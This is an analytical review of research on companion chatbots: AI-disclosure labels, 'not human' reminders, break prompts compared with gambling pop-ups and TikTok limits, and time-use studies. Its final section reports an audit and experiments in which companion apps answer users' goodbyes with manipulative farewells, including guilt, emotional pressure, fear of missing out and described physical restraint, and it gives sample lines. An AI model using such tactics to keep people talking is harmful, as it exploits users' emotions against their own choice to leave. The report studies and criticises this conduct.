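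Labeling a chat partner as an AI also makes people feel less close to it, but doesn't prevent closeness. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) used a procedure that psychologists designed to help strangers become close quickly. Students and a partner took turns answering increasingly personal questions for about 15 minutes. Human volunteers had written some of the partners' answers beforehand, and a language model playing fictional students had written the others.

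In the study of labels, 334 participants rated how close they felt to their conversation partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, ranging from separate to almost fully overlapping. The average rating was 4.17 among those who believed their partner was human and 3.72 among those who believed it was an AI. Closeness grew in both groups over the conversation, by about 1.2 points in the first and 1.0 in the second.

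Festor and colleagues found a weaker effect of labels. In their first experiment, 641 people read relationship advice, half written by humans and half by GPT-4, and rated it on a five-point scale. The AI-written advice scored 4.13 for overall quality under a human label, 4.08 with no label and 3.91 under an AI label, but the differences did not meet the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. These participants judged advice written for someone else, while Rubin and colleagues' participants had described their own troubles and were waiting for an answer. People may care more about who is speaking when they need comfort themselves.

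These experiments mostly measure the effect of correcting people's false belief that they are talking to a human. Rubin and Kleinert compared participants who believed they were talking to a human with participants who believed they were talking to an AI. That comparison is a fair model of the difference an honest answer would have made to Wongbandue, but a poor model of a Replika subscriber seeing her two-hundredth notice, because she never believed the companion was human. She is more like Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants, for whom the label changed almost nothing.

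### The argument that reminders could backfire

Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026 that repeated reminders could do more harm than good. Laestadius led the study of Replika users' Reddit posts, and Campos-Castillo is a media researcher at Michigan State University. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes their article as an opinion paper. They drew their conclusions from earlier research and did not test any reminders themselves.

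In an interview, Campos-Castillo said that laws requiring reminders assume people will become less dependent on a chatbot if they keep hearing that it is not human (Higley, 2026, *Ask the expert*). But several studies show that people who feel connected to chatbots already know this and form strong attachments anyway. For some, talking to something that is not human is part of the appeal, because they believe that a chatbot, unlike a person, will not judge or tease them or turn people at school or work against them.

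A reminder could therefore encourage a user to confide more. Sharing intimate details tends to strengthen emotional attachment, so the reminder might increase the dependence it was meant to reduce. The user might also lose some privacy. WUWM reports that what people tell a chatbot does not have the same protection as a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

The second danger is distress. Campos-Castillo describes a "bittersweet paradox" in which people take comfort from a companion and are sad that it is artificial. A user may find it painful to be told every few hours that her only confidant is not a person. Campos-Castillo also suggests that a vulnerable user might have suicidal thoughts about joining the chatbot in its own reality. She cites two teenagers who died after regularly talking to chatbots, and who had written in their notebooks a phrase from an online community about moving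 to alternate realities. She acknowledges that nobody knows whether their interest in that community, their chatbot use or some outside stress came first. Neither case shows that a reminder contributed to a death.

The two researchers accept that reminders may be useful in some contexts, and they ask for research on wording and timing rather than an end to disclosure. Their doubts concern users who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation.

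### How well the evidence supports each step

The best-supported claim is that knowing a companion is an AI does not prevent attachment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Laestadius's study of Reddit posts found patterns of emotional dependence among Replika users. People posting in a forum about an AI app almost certainly know that it is an AI. The same overview mentions early tests of GPT-4o's voice mode, in which OpenAI's researchers noticed users saying things like "This is our last day together". Kleinert's experiment also supports the claim, and has the advantage that the researchers randomly chose who was told that their partner was an AI.

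Knowing that a chatbot is not human does not seem to prevent other harms either. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports an experiment by the CESifo research network with 12,365 French adults. Half had personal conversations with AI chatbots over 28 days, knowing they were talking to an AI, while the rest went about their lives as usual. The chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but by the end they reported more loneliness and lower life satisfaction than the control group. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time in person with friends and family. The study is a working paper about AI chatbots in general, so dedicated companions might have a larger or smaller effect.

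The idea that people confide more because the listener is not human has less support. In Kleinert's study, participants wrote shorter answers when they thought their partner was an AI, which the researchers took as a sign of lower motivation. Another experiment, summarised in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found that 25 minutes of emotional disclosure brought similar benefits whether people believed they were talking to an AI or a human. Neither result rules out the commentary's claim, which is about people who sought out a chatbot, perhaps because they feared being judged. Kleinert, by contrast, recruited students and excluded anyone with mental health difficulties.

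Evidence that confiding deepens attachment is mixed. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion users, found that some expressed dependency after sharing their problems and receiving support. Emotional dependence on the AI occurred together with a relational harm 25 times in the data, most often with dependency (11) or negative emotions (10). These counts are small and don't establish causation.

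Kleinert and colleagues measured confiding more directly, by counting words about the self, emotions and social life. Among participants who had discussed personal topics, those who used more of these words did not feel significantly closer to their partner (a correlation of 0.12), but they did feel closer when their partner used more of them (0.24). The language model's fictional students used more of these words than the human volunteers did, which may be why participants who took them for humans felt closer to them than to real people. If the same is true of companions, what the chatbot makes up about itself may affect closeness more than anything the user reveals. A notice would not remove these made-up details, but a rule on what a chatbot may claim about itself could remove some of them.

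One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be no one else. This is close to the sadness that Campos-Castillo describes, and the participant felt it without any legally required reminder. It is unknown whether a reminder would deepen that feeling, and it might also prompt some people to call a friend. Sadness at an accurate thought is not in itself a loss of autonomy, and it can be a reason to change something. But for a person who has no one to call, a reminder would bring sadness that she could do little about.

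### Telling users that the companion has no feelings

According to Higley, New York's reminder must state that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion" as well as that it is not human. Users may not already accept the statement about emotion, because a user may be sure that she is talking to software and still half believe that it misses her. The Replika users who felt guilty about neglecting their companion had evidently taken its loneliness seriously, at least in part. For them, the statement about emotion would be more informative than another reminder that they were not talking to a person.

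Research on anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human qualities in things that are not human, gives some reason to think that disclosure could help. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) reports the results of the trial whose early findings Guingrich described to Adam. Over 21 days, companion use had no significant effect on people's social health and relationships overall. But participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. People with a stronger desire for social connection were more likely to see it that way.

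If a reminder made the companion seem less humanlike, it might therefore weaken the companion's influence, for better or worse, but the trial did not test this inference. A user's wish for connection may also be stronger than the reminder's effect. New York's wording would also compete with the chatbot's own messages, since an operator could display the notice and then let the chatbot write that it had been lonely all day.

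Not everyone would welcome the effect. In *Chatbots as social companions* (2023), regular users described their relationships with companion chatbots as good for their social health, while people who did not use them expected harm. The users may have been inclined to defend a product they had chosen, but the non-users were judging something they had not tried. A reminder that made a contented user enjoy her companion less would leave her worse off without correcting any mistake about what it was.

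### The experiment nobody appears to have run

No published trial appears to have tested whether repeated "not human" reminders in companion chats make users less attached, more talkative or more distressed. Legislators in New York and California therefore required these reminders without direct evidence that they work, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's warning against them also lacks direct evidence of harm. The label experiments don't answer the question because their participants learned about the partner only once, in a single session.

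A suitable trial would not be hard to design. Researchers could recruit regular users of a companion app and randomly assign them to receive no reminders, New York's full wording, or that wording without the sentence about emotion. Over several weeks, they would record how much users confided, how attached they felt, and how they were sleeping and socialising. They would need enough isolated users to tell whether reminders affected that group differently, and a plan to help anyone who became distressed. The French experiment lasted 28 days and Guingrich and Graziano's lasted 21, so a trial of this length is feasible.

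Operators could get some evidence sooner from records they already hold. They could compare reminders the way Chai compared versions of its chatbot, and they could compare adults in New York with similar adults in states that do not require notices, before and after November 2025. Because most sessions are short, that second comparison would mainly test the opening notice.

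## Reminding users to take a break

Break reminders persuade only a few people to stop. In the best real-world test, on an online slot machine site, between 0.7% and 1.4% of long sessions ended when the message appeared. Neither OpenAI nor Character.AI appears to have published figures on whether reminders shorten conversations. It is also unclear how much users would benefit from shorter conversations, because researchers have not established that time spent with a companion is what harms them.

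### How a reminder could work, and how it can fail

A conversation with a companion chatbot has no natural end. Films finish and friends get tired, but the chatbot replies at any hour, and each reply gives the user something to answer. A user who meant to sleep at eleven can easily still be chatting at one in the morning.

A reminder that covered the chat would briefly break a user's absorption. If it told her that she had been talking for two hours, she might learn something, because people lose track of time when a conversation absorbs them. It would also give her a stopping point, so she would not have to find one herself mid-conversation.

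The same reminder could easily fail. After seeing it every night for a month, she may close it without reading it, an effect psychologists call habituation. Closing it takes one tap, which is easier than ending a conversation she is enjoying. A reminder at one o'clock comes two hours too late for someone who wanted to be asleep at eleven. If the companion's last message was a plea to stay, it will still be on the screen after she closes the reminder. The reminder also doesn't prevent an operator with a reward model like Chai's from continuing to choose the replies most likely to keep her there.

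Regulators can reduce some of these problems. New Zealand requires slot machines to interrupt play at irregular intervals of no more than 30 minutes, according to *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021). The irregular timing may slow habituation because players can't predict the next message, and the first message arrives fairly early. Neither feature would change what the machine does after the player presses "continue".

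### What OpenAI and Character.AI introduced

OpenAI began showing break reminders in ChatGPT on 4 August 2025, according to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025). The reminders were for all users, including adults. Kumar reports in *ChatGPT will soon remind you to take a break* (2025) that the prompt opens with "Just checking in", tells users they have been chatting for a while, and asks whether this is a good time for a break. Users can click one button to keep chatting or another to mark the message as helpful, according to Mahavadi's *ChatGPT Introduces Break Prompts for Better Focus*.

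A user who has lost track of time would learn more from "two hours and ten minutes" than from "a while", and OpenAI has that figure. The company presented the feature under the heading "Keeping you in control of your time", but OpenAI decides when the reminders appear. It promised them during "long sessions" and said it would keep adjusting their timing to make them feel natural.

The reminders probably have little effect on OpenAI's own measure of success. According to 9to5Mac, the company says it measures success by return visits, not session length, so a user who takes a break tonight and comes back tomorrow still counts as a success. Chai's experiments suggest this is realistic, since the version of its chatbot that best kept users for a month was not the one with the longest conversations. Even a sincere break reminder can leave the habit of returning unchanged.

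Character.AI went much further, though only for minors. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. By then, several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children, according to Nolan (2025) in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*. The company had already introduced notifications about time spent on the platform, a parental monitoring tool, a filtered choice of characters and restrictions on romantic conversations, according to TechBriefly (2025).

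In the meantime the company limited minors to two hours of chat a day and planned to lower that limit over the following weeks, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*. It also began checking users' ages. The ban took effect on 25 November, and teenagers can still use the platform to make videos, stories and streams, as Australia's eSafety Commissioner explains.

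TechBriefly says the earlier safeguards contributed to a fall in the number of users under 18. This is weak evidence that the time notifications had an effect, because the company had introduced several measures and any of them might have caused the fall. Teenagers seem more likely to have left because of restrictions on romantic conversations than because of a message about the time. The ban suggests that Character.AI did not expect notifications to solve its problems with minors, although pressure from courts and regulators may have influenced the decision more than any judgment about what worked.

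Taking a companion away carries a risk that a reminder does not. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* quotes an expert warning parents that the weeks around the ban could be "a vulnerable time", because some suicidal behaviour has followed the abrupt loss of a chatbot. The article also describes a 14-year-old boy in Florida who became despondent when his mother took away his phone as a punishment. After his death, she described his state as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. One case can't show how common such reactions are, but it is a reason to reduce access gradually, as Character.AI planned to do, and to offer help during that time.

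### What pop-up messages do to slot machine players

Online gambling provides better evidence about reminders than any chatbot does, because gambling sites record exactly when each player stops. In 2011 one operator began interrupting anyone who played 1,000 slot games in a row, which takes about an hour. The message was "You have now played 1,000 slot games. Do you want to continue?" It stayed on the screen until the player chose yes or no, and choosing no closed the game.

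In *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up*, Auer and Griffiths (2015) describe an earlier study of that change that they did with a colleague. They compared 400,000 sessions from before the message was introduced with 400,000 from after. Of the few thousand players who reached 1,000 games, five stopped at exactly that point without the message and 45 did so with it.

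The researchers thought a better message might do more, so they wrote one. From September 2013, players who reached 1,000 games read that few people play that long and that the chance of winning does not rise with time. They also read that a break often helps and that they could choose its length. The researchers compared 800,000 sessions from the three months before the change with 800,000 from the three months after.

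Players ended 75 of 11,232 long sessions (0.67%) when the original message appeared, and 169 of 11,878 (about 1.4%) when the longer one did. The new wording roughly doubled the share of sessions that ended, but players still continued in more than 98% of cases. The study cannot show which sentence made the difference, or whether players noticed the message more because it was longer.

These figures may understate the effect, because they count only players who stopped at once and exclude anyone who thought about the message and left at, say, game 1,200. But sessions that ended just after 1,000 games were about as common as sessions that ended just before, so there is no sign of many players finishing a few last games and leaving. The researchers did not assign players to the two messages at random, and many of the same people probably saw both.

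A player who needed the message could not count on obeying it. In the operator's records, 98 of the 139 players who stopped at least once after seeing the longer message also ignored it at least once in another session. Auer and Griffiths do not report which came first, so players may have become habituated to the message, or their responses may just have varied from night to night.

Only about 1.5% of sessions lasted for 1,000 games, so few players saw the longer message, and it ended roughly one session in 4,700. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* notes that a message at this threshold probably reaches only the most intense gamblers. They may need it most, but by the time it appears they have been playing for an hour.

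There is little research on when to show a reminder. Auer and Griffiths cite one experiment in which a message after 60 minutes worked better than messages after 15, 30 or 45 minutes, and another study in which moving the message from 60 minutes to 30 made players no more likely to stop. They conclude that an hour is probably the best time for people who play excessively. California's three-hour reminder comes much later than any of these.

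### Why reviews give a more hopeful figure

Bjørseth and colleagues combined 18 papers on gambling pop-ups and found a moderate effect on behaviour, a difference between groups of about half a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* of about 0.5). This seems hard to reconcile at first with a message that 98% of players ignored.

Part of the answer lies in how researchers calculate effect sizes for yes-or-no outcomes. They start from the ratio between the two groups, and Auer and Griffiths put theirs at 2.13. They then take its natural logarithm and divide by 1.81:

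ln(2.13) / 1.81 ≈ 0.42

The formula uses only the ratio, so a message that raised the share of people stopping from 0.67% to 1.4% has an effect size of 0.42, close to the average in the review. By the same formula, the ninefold increase in the earlier study would have an effect size of about 1.2. Researchers would normally call that very large, although it amounted to 40 more people. A regulator also needs the percentages to know how many people will stop.

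Fourteen of the 18 papers in the review report only laboratory experiments, often with students, who may be more willing to follow advice when a researcher has recruited them. The effects in real gambling settings were not significantly smaller, but there were only four of those to compare. Results varied widely between studies, and only two papers included a follow-up, one of one week and the other of two. The review supports the claim that messages can change what people do during the session in which they see them. It has almost no evidence on whether the effect lasts through months of repetition, as a law on companion chatbots would need it to.

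### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

The best-known figures on time reminders for teenagers come from a lawsuit that the attorney general of Kentucky filed against TikTok in October 2024. Faulty redactions in the complaint let reporters read passages about the company's internal research before a judge sealed the document. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024), published by the American broadcaster NPR, reports on those passages.

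TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for minors in March 2023. The limit is a prompt that teenagers can easily bypass or switch off, according to the complaint. When the company tested it, average use among teenagers fell 1.4%, from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107.

A small average change can hide a useful effect on a few people. If 3% of teenagers had each stopped 50 minutes sooner and nobody else had changed, the average would also have fallen by a minute and a half. But the published passages don't break the figure down or explain how TikTok ran the test.

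According to the complaint, one measure of the tool's success was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and a project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports the complaint's claim that the company planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%, or nearly 11 minutes a day. The actual fall was far smaller than TikTok had expected and approved as acceptable, according to a passage quoted by Louisville Public Media (2024). Kentucky alleges that the company left the tool unchanged.

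A TikTok spokesman told Allyn and colleagues that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context. Nobody outside the case can check this without the full documents, and a state suing a company has a strong incentive to choose the most damaging lines. The measured fall in use is harder to dismiss than the quotations because it would be small in any context.

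The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) similarly describes TikTok's time-management tools as "easy to dismiss" and as adding little friction. The Commission drew on TikTok's risk assessments and internal data, as well as interviews with addiction experts. Its findings are preliminary, and TikTok can still contest them. The Commission wants effective breaks, including at night, but it also wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time and change how it recommends videos.

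The TikTok case is a reason to ask operators of companion chatbots for their own figures. An operator can easily run the same test by showing reminders to half its users. If a company publicises a reminder but not the test result, outsiders can't tell whether it kept the version that helps users or the one that costs it least.

### What carries over to a chatbot

Based on the gambling and TikTok results, a reasonable first guess is that a dismissible reminder will stop a small minority of companion chatbot users and hardly change average use. The slot machine message was in some ways stronger than anything California requires, because it halted the game, gave an exact count and had a button that closed the session.

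Leaving a companion may also be harder than leaving a slot machine, because the user may feel guilty about neglecting the companion. In the gambling studies, the slot machine behaved the same after the message as before it. If a user tells her companion about a reminder, however, the chatbot may agree that she should rest or ask her to stay a little longer. The gambling studies may therefore overestimate what a reminder would achieve where an operator lets its chatbot ask users to stay.

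Chatbots could also give better reminders. The longer slot machine message corrected a mistaken reason to keep playing, the belief that a win becomes more likely with time. A companion chatbot could similarly tell the user that it will not be lonely while she sleeps. It could also stop introducing new topics as a chosen bedtime approaches, or suggest a pause when a topic is finished. These changes need no new technology, but operators would have to be willing to end some conversations early.

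Timing break reminders by the clock is riskier in a conversation than in a game. A message after an hour could interrupt someone describing the worst day of her life, or thoughts of suicide. A slot machine player loses nothing if a message interrupts the 1,000th game, but a chatbot user might take "is this a good time for a break?" as a rejection. It would be sensible to delay the reminder by a few minutes in such cases, and never to use it in place of a referral to a crisis service.

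The largest difference between slot machines and companion chatbots is what people gain by stopping. Slot machines keep part of what players stake, so playing for an hour less saves money on average. It is less certain what users gain from spending an hour less with a companion chatbot.

### Whether time is the harm

A time-based reminder makes sense if longer use is worse for people. As evidence that it is, lawmakers and journalists might most naturally cite *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The study includes a randomised experiment, but its findings about time do not come from the randomised comparisons.

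The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a kind of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or anything the participant liked). At the end they measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence on the chatbot on a scale from 1 to 5, adjusting for each person's earlier scores.

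| Comparison | Loneliness | Emotional dependence | Did the researchers assign it at random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice instead of text | −0.04 | −0.07 | Yes |
| Engaging voice instead of text | −0.03 | −0.11 | Yes |
| Personal instead of open-ended topics | +0.03 | −0.06 | Yes |
| More time per day | +0.03 | +0.10 | No |

The numbers are regression coefficients, and a minus sign means less loneliness or dependence. All are statistically significant, but those in the first three rows are small. People who talked about personal matters ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than people who talked about whatever they liked.

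The first three rows also need care because the researchers compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, although the assigned conditions changed how long people talked. Participants spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Holding time equal leaves out any effect the engaging voice had by keeping people talking longer, which is the effect that matters most for a break reminder.

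Only the last row seems to support time limits, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish causation here. Participants who used the chatbot more each day finished the month lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with other people, but they chose how long to chat. A participant who quarrelled with a friend in the second week might have felt lonelier and used ChatGPT more as a result, which would produce the same figures. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so the researchers can't tell whether the small overall changes in loneliness and socialising over the month came from ChatGPT or from the season.

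Use was also light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28. The study therefore can't show what happens in the third hour of a conversation. If the link between time and loneliness is real, it appears at levels of use too low to trigger a break reminder.

Trials with a chatbot-free group have found different effects on loneliness. In a 21-day trial, Guingrich and Graziano compared people who chatted with Replika for at least ten minutes a day with people who played word games such as Wordle. They found no significant overall effect on social health, and no significant difference in loneliness among the 155 who finished. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. In the much larger French experiment, the chatbot group ended up lonelier than people who carried on as usual. A trial of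 155 people could easily miss a small effect, and Guingrich and Graziano compared chatting with word games rather than with ordinary life.

Guingrich and Graziano also tested whether the companion was habit-forming. They predicted that Replika would be no harder to give up than the word games, and four weeks after the trial they asked participants whether they were still doing their assigned activity. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the word games proved more habit-forming. This is a reason not to call companions addictive by nature, but it tells us less about people who seek out a companion because they are lonely, since the researchers recruited the participants and paid them to chat.

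*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship with AI predicted lower well-being, and that less contact with other people accounted for the link. The study was observational, and nearly two-thirds of the original group did not return, though the researchers corrected statistically for dropout.

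If companions do harm mainly by replacing human contact, time spent chatting is a poor measure of that harm. An hour of chat would reduce a user's human contact if it replaced dinner with friends, but not if it filled a sleepless night. The content of a chat can matter even more, as in Thongbue Wongbandue's short conversation with Big sis Billie.

None of these trials assigned people to longer or shorter conversations, so they could not test the assumption behind break reminders. Fang and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could instead respond to increasing use by becoming more emotionally distant and encouraging the user to see other people. This would change the conversation itself, but a lonely user might feel that another friend was losing interest.

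### Reminding users of a limit they chose

The uncertainty about harm matters less for a user who has decided when to stop. If she meant to sleep at eleven, she doesn't need a study to know that she would be better off in bed. A reminder at eleven would help her keep to her own plan, while one that an operator or legislator has set to appear after three hours applies someone else's judgment of how much is too much.

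Several gambling experiments have tested reminders of this kind. Players set a spending limit before they start, and a message appears when they reach it. Auer and Griffiths report that players who see the message are more likely to stop than those who don't. Four of the 18 papers that Bjørseth and colleagues combined concern such limits, so some of the average benefit they found comes from reminding players of their own decisions, not from general advice. *Personalized Behavioral Feedback for Online Gamblers* cautions that the early experiments on spending limits were small and done in laboratories. Most compared a reminder with no reminder, so they do not prove that a chosen limit works better than an imposed one.

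The case for letting users choose their own limits rests as much on autonomy as on these results. A chosen limit gives the user a reason to stop that she has already accepted, and it leaves alone people who enjoy long evenings with a companion and don't want to shorten them. An app could ask at the start of a conversation when she would like to finish, before she is absorbed in it.

The limit's strength would depend on how easily the user could change it. If she could extend it with one tap at eleven o'clock, it would only be a better-timed reminder. Delaying any change until the next day would keep her earlier decision in force for the night. Some users would resent the delay, and there should be an exception for anyone in distress, but she would at least have asked for the restriction. The operator would also have to stop the chatbot from talking her out of it.

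Limits that users choose do little for people who never set one, who may include the heaviest users. Such limits may also suit adults better than children. Allyn and colleagues report that, according to a TikTok document, minors lack the "executive function to control their screen time", while young adults have it. The Nebraska Attorney General, who is also suing TikTok, has released excerpts in which the company describes young users as having "minimal ability to self-regulate effectively". If TikTok's researchers were right, a reminder that leaves the decision to the user is least suited to minors, the only group to whom California's reminder applies.

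## What happens when a user says goodbye

When a user says goodbye, whether or not a reminder prompted her to stop, the companion may reply with a manipulative farewell, which uses guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep her talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that five popular apps replied this way to 37% of goodbyes. In the paper's main experiment, these replies kept people in the chat 26 to 82 seconds longer on average, although everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

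### How often people announce that they are leaving

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots, since nobody has to. They searched three sets of conversations for 60 farewell expressions, including abbreviations such as "gtg" and "ttyl". A farewell appeared in 23.2% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 with Flourish, a wellness companion. The third set came from an earlier study in which people talked to a GPT-4 companion every day for a week, and 11.8% of its 2,198 conversations included a farewell.

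Across all three sets, about one conversation in eight included a goodbye. The figure of nearly a quarter in the paper's discussion is true only of Cleverbot. The rate was higher in longer conversations and passed 50% in some of the longest. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the researchers searched whole conversations and an expression is more likely to appear in a longer one. If the rest is real, the most absorbed users are also the most likely to tell the operator that they are about to leave.

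A user who closes the app without saying goodbye never sees a manipulative farewell. If one conversation in eight ended with a goodbye and 37% of goodbyes drew a manipulative reply, about one conversation in 20 would include one. A user who had three conversations a day would then see one about once a week. These estimates are rough because the two rates come from different apps.

### What six apps replied

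For the audit, the researchers had GPT-4o play the user instead of recruiting people. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a stock goodbye such as "It's time for me to head out". The researchers collected 200 replies from each of six apps. The abstract calls these 1,200 "real farewells", although no real user was saying goodbye. Two of the researchers then sorted the replies into six tactics and agreed almost every time.

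| Tactic | What the reply does | Invented example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | "Already? You'd only just started telling me about the new job." | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that leaving will hurt the companion | "I'll just wait here in the dark until you remember me." | 21% |
| Emotional pressure to respond | Demands an answer | "Hang on, where are you going? Who with?" | 20% |
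| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | "Okay, but I was about to show you what I made for your birthday." | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | Describes stopping the user from leaving | "She steps in front of the door. 'Not yet.'" | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had said nothing | "So which of the two films did you prefer?" | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.

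PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish never did. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose written into its charter, and was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time. Its result shows that a companion app can respond to a goodbye without manipulation, but one app isn't enough to tell whether the business model, the mission or the chatbot's instructions made the difference.

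An early version of the paper gave the overall rate as 43%, and the latest gives 37.4%, which is the average for the five apps that used these tactics. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. The paper does not explain the revision, and its discussion still says "nearly half", which fits the old figure better. The four apps other than Chai average 43.4%, so the drop could come from a change in how the researchers counted Chai's replies, but that is a guess from the arithmetic.

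Premature exit was the most common tactic, and some readers will find the definition too strict because it counts replies such as "Leaving already?", which a friend might say out of ordinary warmth. Excluding all premature-exit replies, 246 of the 1,000 goodbyes on the five apps still drew another tactic. All the apps' replies came after only four exchanges with a new account or in a fresh conversation, so they were not a response to months of intimacy.

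### A chatbot called Jessie

The researchers ran three preregistered experiments, with hypotheses and analyses recorded beforehand, to test whether these replies change what people do. The abstract mentions 3,300 nationally representative American adults, but the experiments included 3,458 people after exclusions, and only two of the three used nationally representative samples.

In the main experiment, 1,161 people talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-4 to imitate the popular apps. A pop-up then told them that their required time was over and asked them to send one of three ready-made goodbyes. Jessie's reply depended on each person's randomly assigned group. The control group received a friendly goodbye wishing them a calm and peaceful day, and the other groups received one of five manipulative farewells taken from the audit. Participants could then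 press a button to end the conversation or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Messages the user then sent | Words | Seconds in the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly goodbye (control) | 0.23 | 2.5 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 17.4 | 98 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 1.59 | 16.1 | 63 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 1.46 | 13.8 | 55 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 10.5 | 43 |
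| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 9.9 | 42 |

Each of the five tactics in the experiment increased all three measures. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports this effect for all six, but the experiment did not test the sixth tactic, which was to ignore the goodbye.

The paper's best-known claim, that manipulative farewells raise engagement "by up to 14×", comes from the fear-of-missing-out group. Jessie told these participants that she wanted to say one more thing before they went. The figure is the increase in messages divided by the control group's average:

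(3.60 − 0.23) / 0.23 ≈ 14.7

The multiple is large mainly because the baseline is tiny. The control group sent about one message for every four participants, since most had no reason to write again after a friendly goodbye. The strongest tactic added 3.4 short messages and 82 seconds.

The experiment can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of leaving the user something to answer. A control reply such as "Take care" closes the conversation, while a manipulative one such as "one more thing" invites the user to ask what it is. No group received a harmless reply that also invited an answer, such as an offer to remind the user about tomorrow's exam.

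### Curiosity, anger and politeness

After the chat, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read Jessie's reply, and how interested they had been in continuing for enjoyment. The researchers then used mediation analysis to estimate how much of each tactic's effect passed through each feeling.

Curiosity partly explained why the fear-of-missing-out tactic increased messages, words and time. Anger partly explained the increase in messages and words under every tactic, but not the extra time. De Freitas and colleagues explain the anger as reactance, the urge to push back when someone seems to be restricting your freedom. An angry user writes a brief protest and leaves. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects.

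A second experiment, with 1,160 people, compared the fear-of-missing-out reply with a neutral goodbye after either five or 15 minutes of conversation. The tactic worked equally well at both lengths. Curiosity averaged about 68 out of 100 among people who saw the fear-of-missing-out reply and about 51 among those who saw the neutral one, while enjoyment stayed at 56 to 58 in every group. This is the best evidence that the tactic keeps people in a conversation without making it more enjoyable.

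The explanations are less certain than the effects. The researchers randomly assigned the replies, but participants' feelings were only self-reported, after the chat had ended. Someone who had stayed for five minutes might infer from this that she had been curious. Participants who reported more curiosity also tended to report more enjoyment (a correlation of 0.74), which makes the two hard to tell apart.

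The ratings also did not measure politeness, which was more common than curiosity or anger in participants' written replies. In 250 conversations where the participant replied to a manipulative farewell, about 43% answered politely, 31% showed curiosity and 15% objected. In one polite reply, a person whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm offered to come back "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

Three-quarters of the 250 also repeated that they were leaving. The paper counts their messages as engagement, and the messages would look like interest in an operator's records, but many were second attempts to leave the conversation.

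The researchers had told participants before they began that Jessie was an AI companion, but that disclosure did not prevent any of this. People can be polite to something they know has no feelings. *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) compares companions to the Tamagotchi, a toy from 1996 that "died" if its owner neglected it. Children and adults knew it was not sentient and looked after it anyway.

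### What a manipulative farewell costs the company

An operator might drop these tactics voluntarily if they drove customers away. In the final experiment, 1,137 people read a two-line exchange in which a user of a fictional app said goodbye and the companion answered. They rated on 100-point scales whether they would stop using the app, warn others about it or hold the company legally responsible.

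The cruder tactics increased participants' intention to quit, which averaged 46 after a neutral reply, 60 after emotional pressure, 70 after emotional neglect and 74 after physical restraint. Participants were also more willing to criticise the company publicly after each of these three tactics. Few thought the company deserved to be sued, but physical restraint raised the average on that question from 17 to 37.

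Fear of missing out posed no measurable risk to the company. None of its ratings differed significantly from those for the neutral reply, and the intention to quit was slightly lower, at 43. Premature exit raised only the rating of the company's legal liability, from 58 to 66, but the paper's discussion still groups it with the tactics that carried no extra risk.

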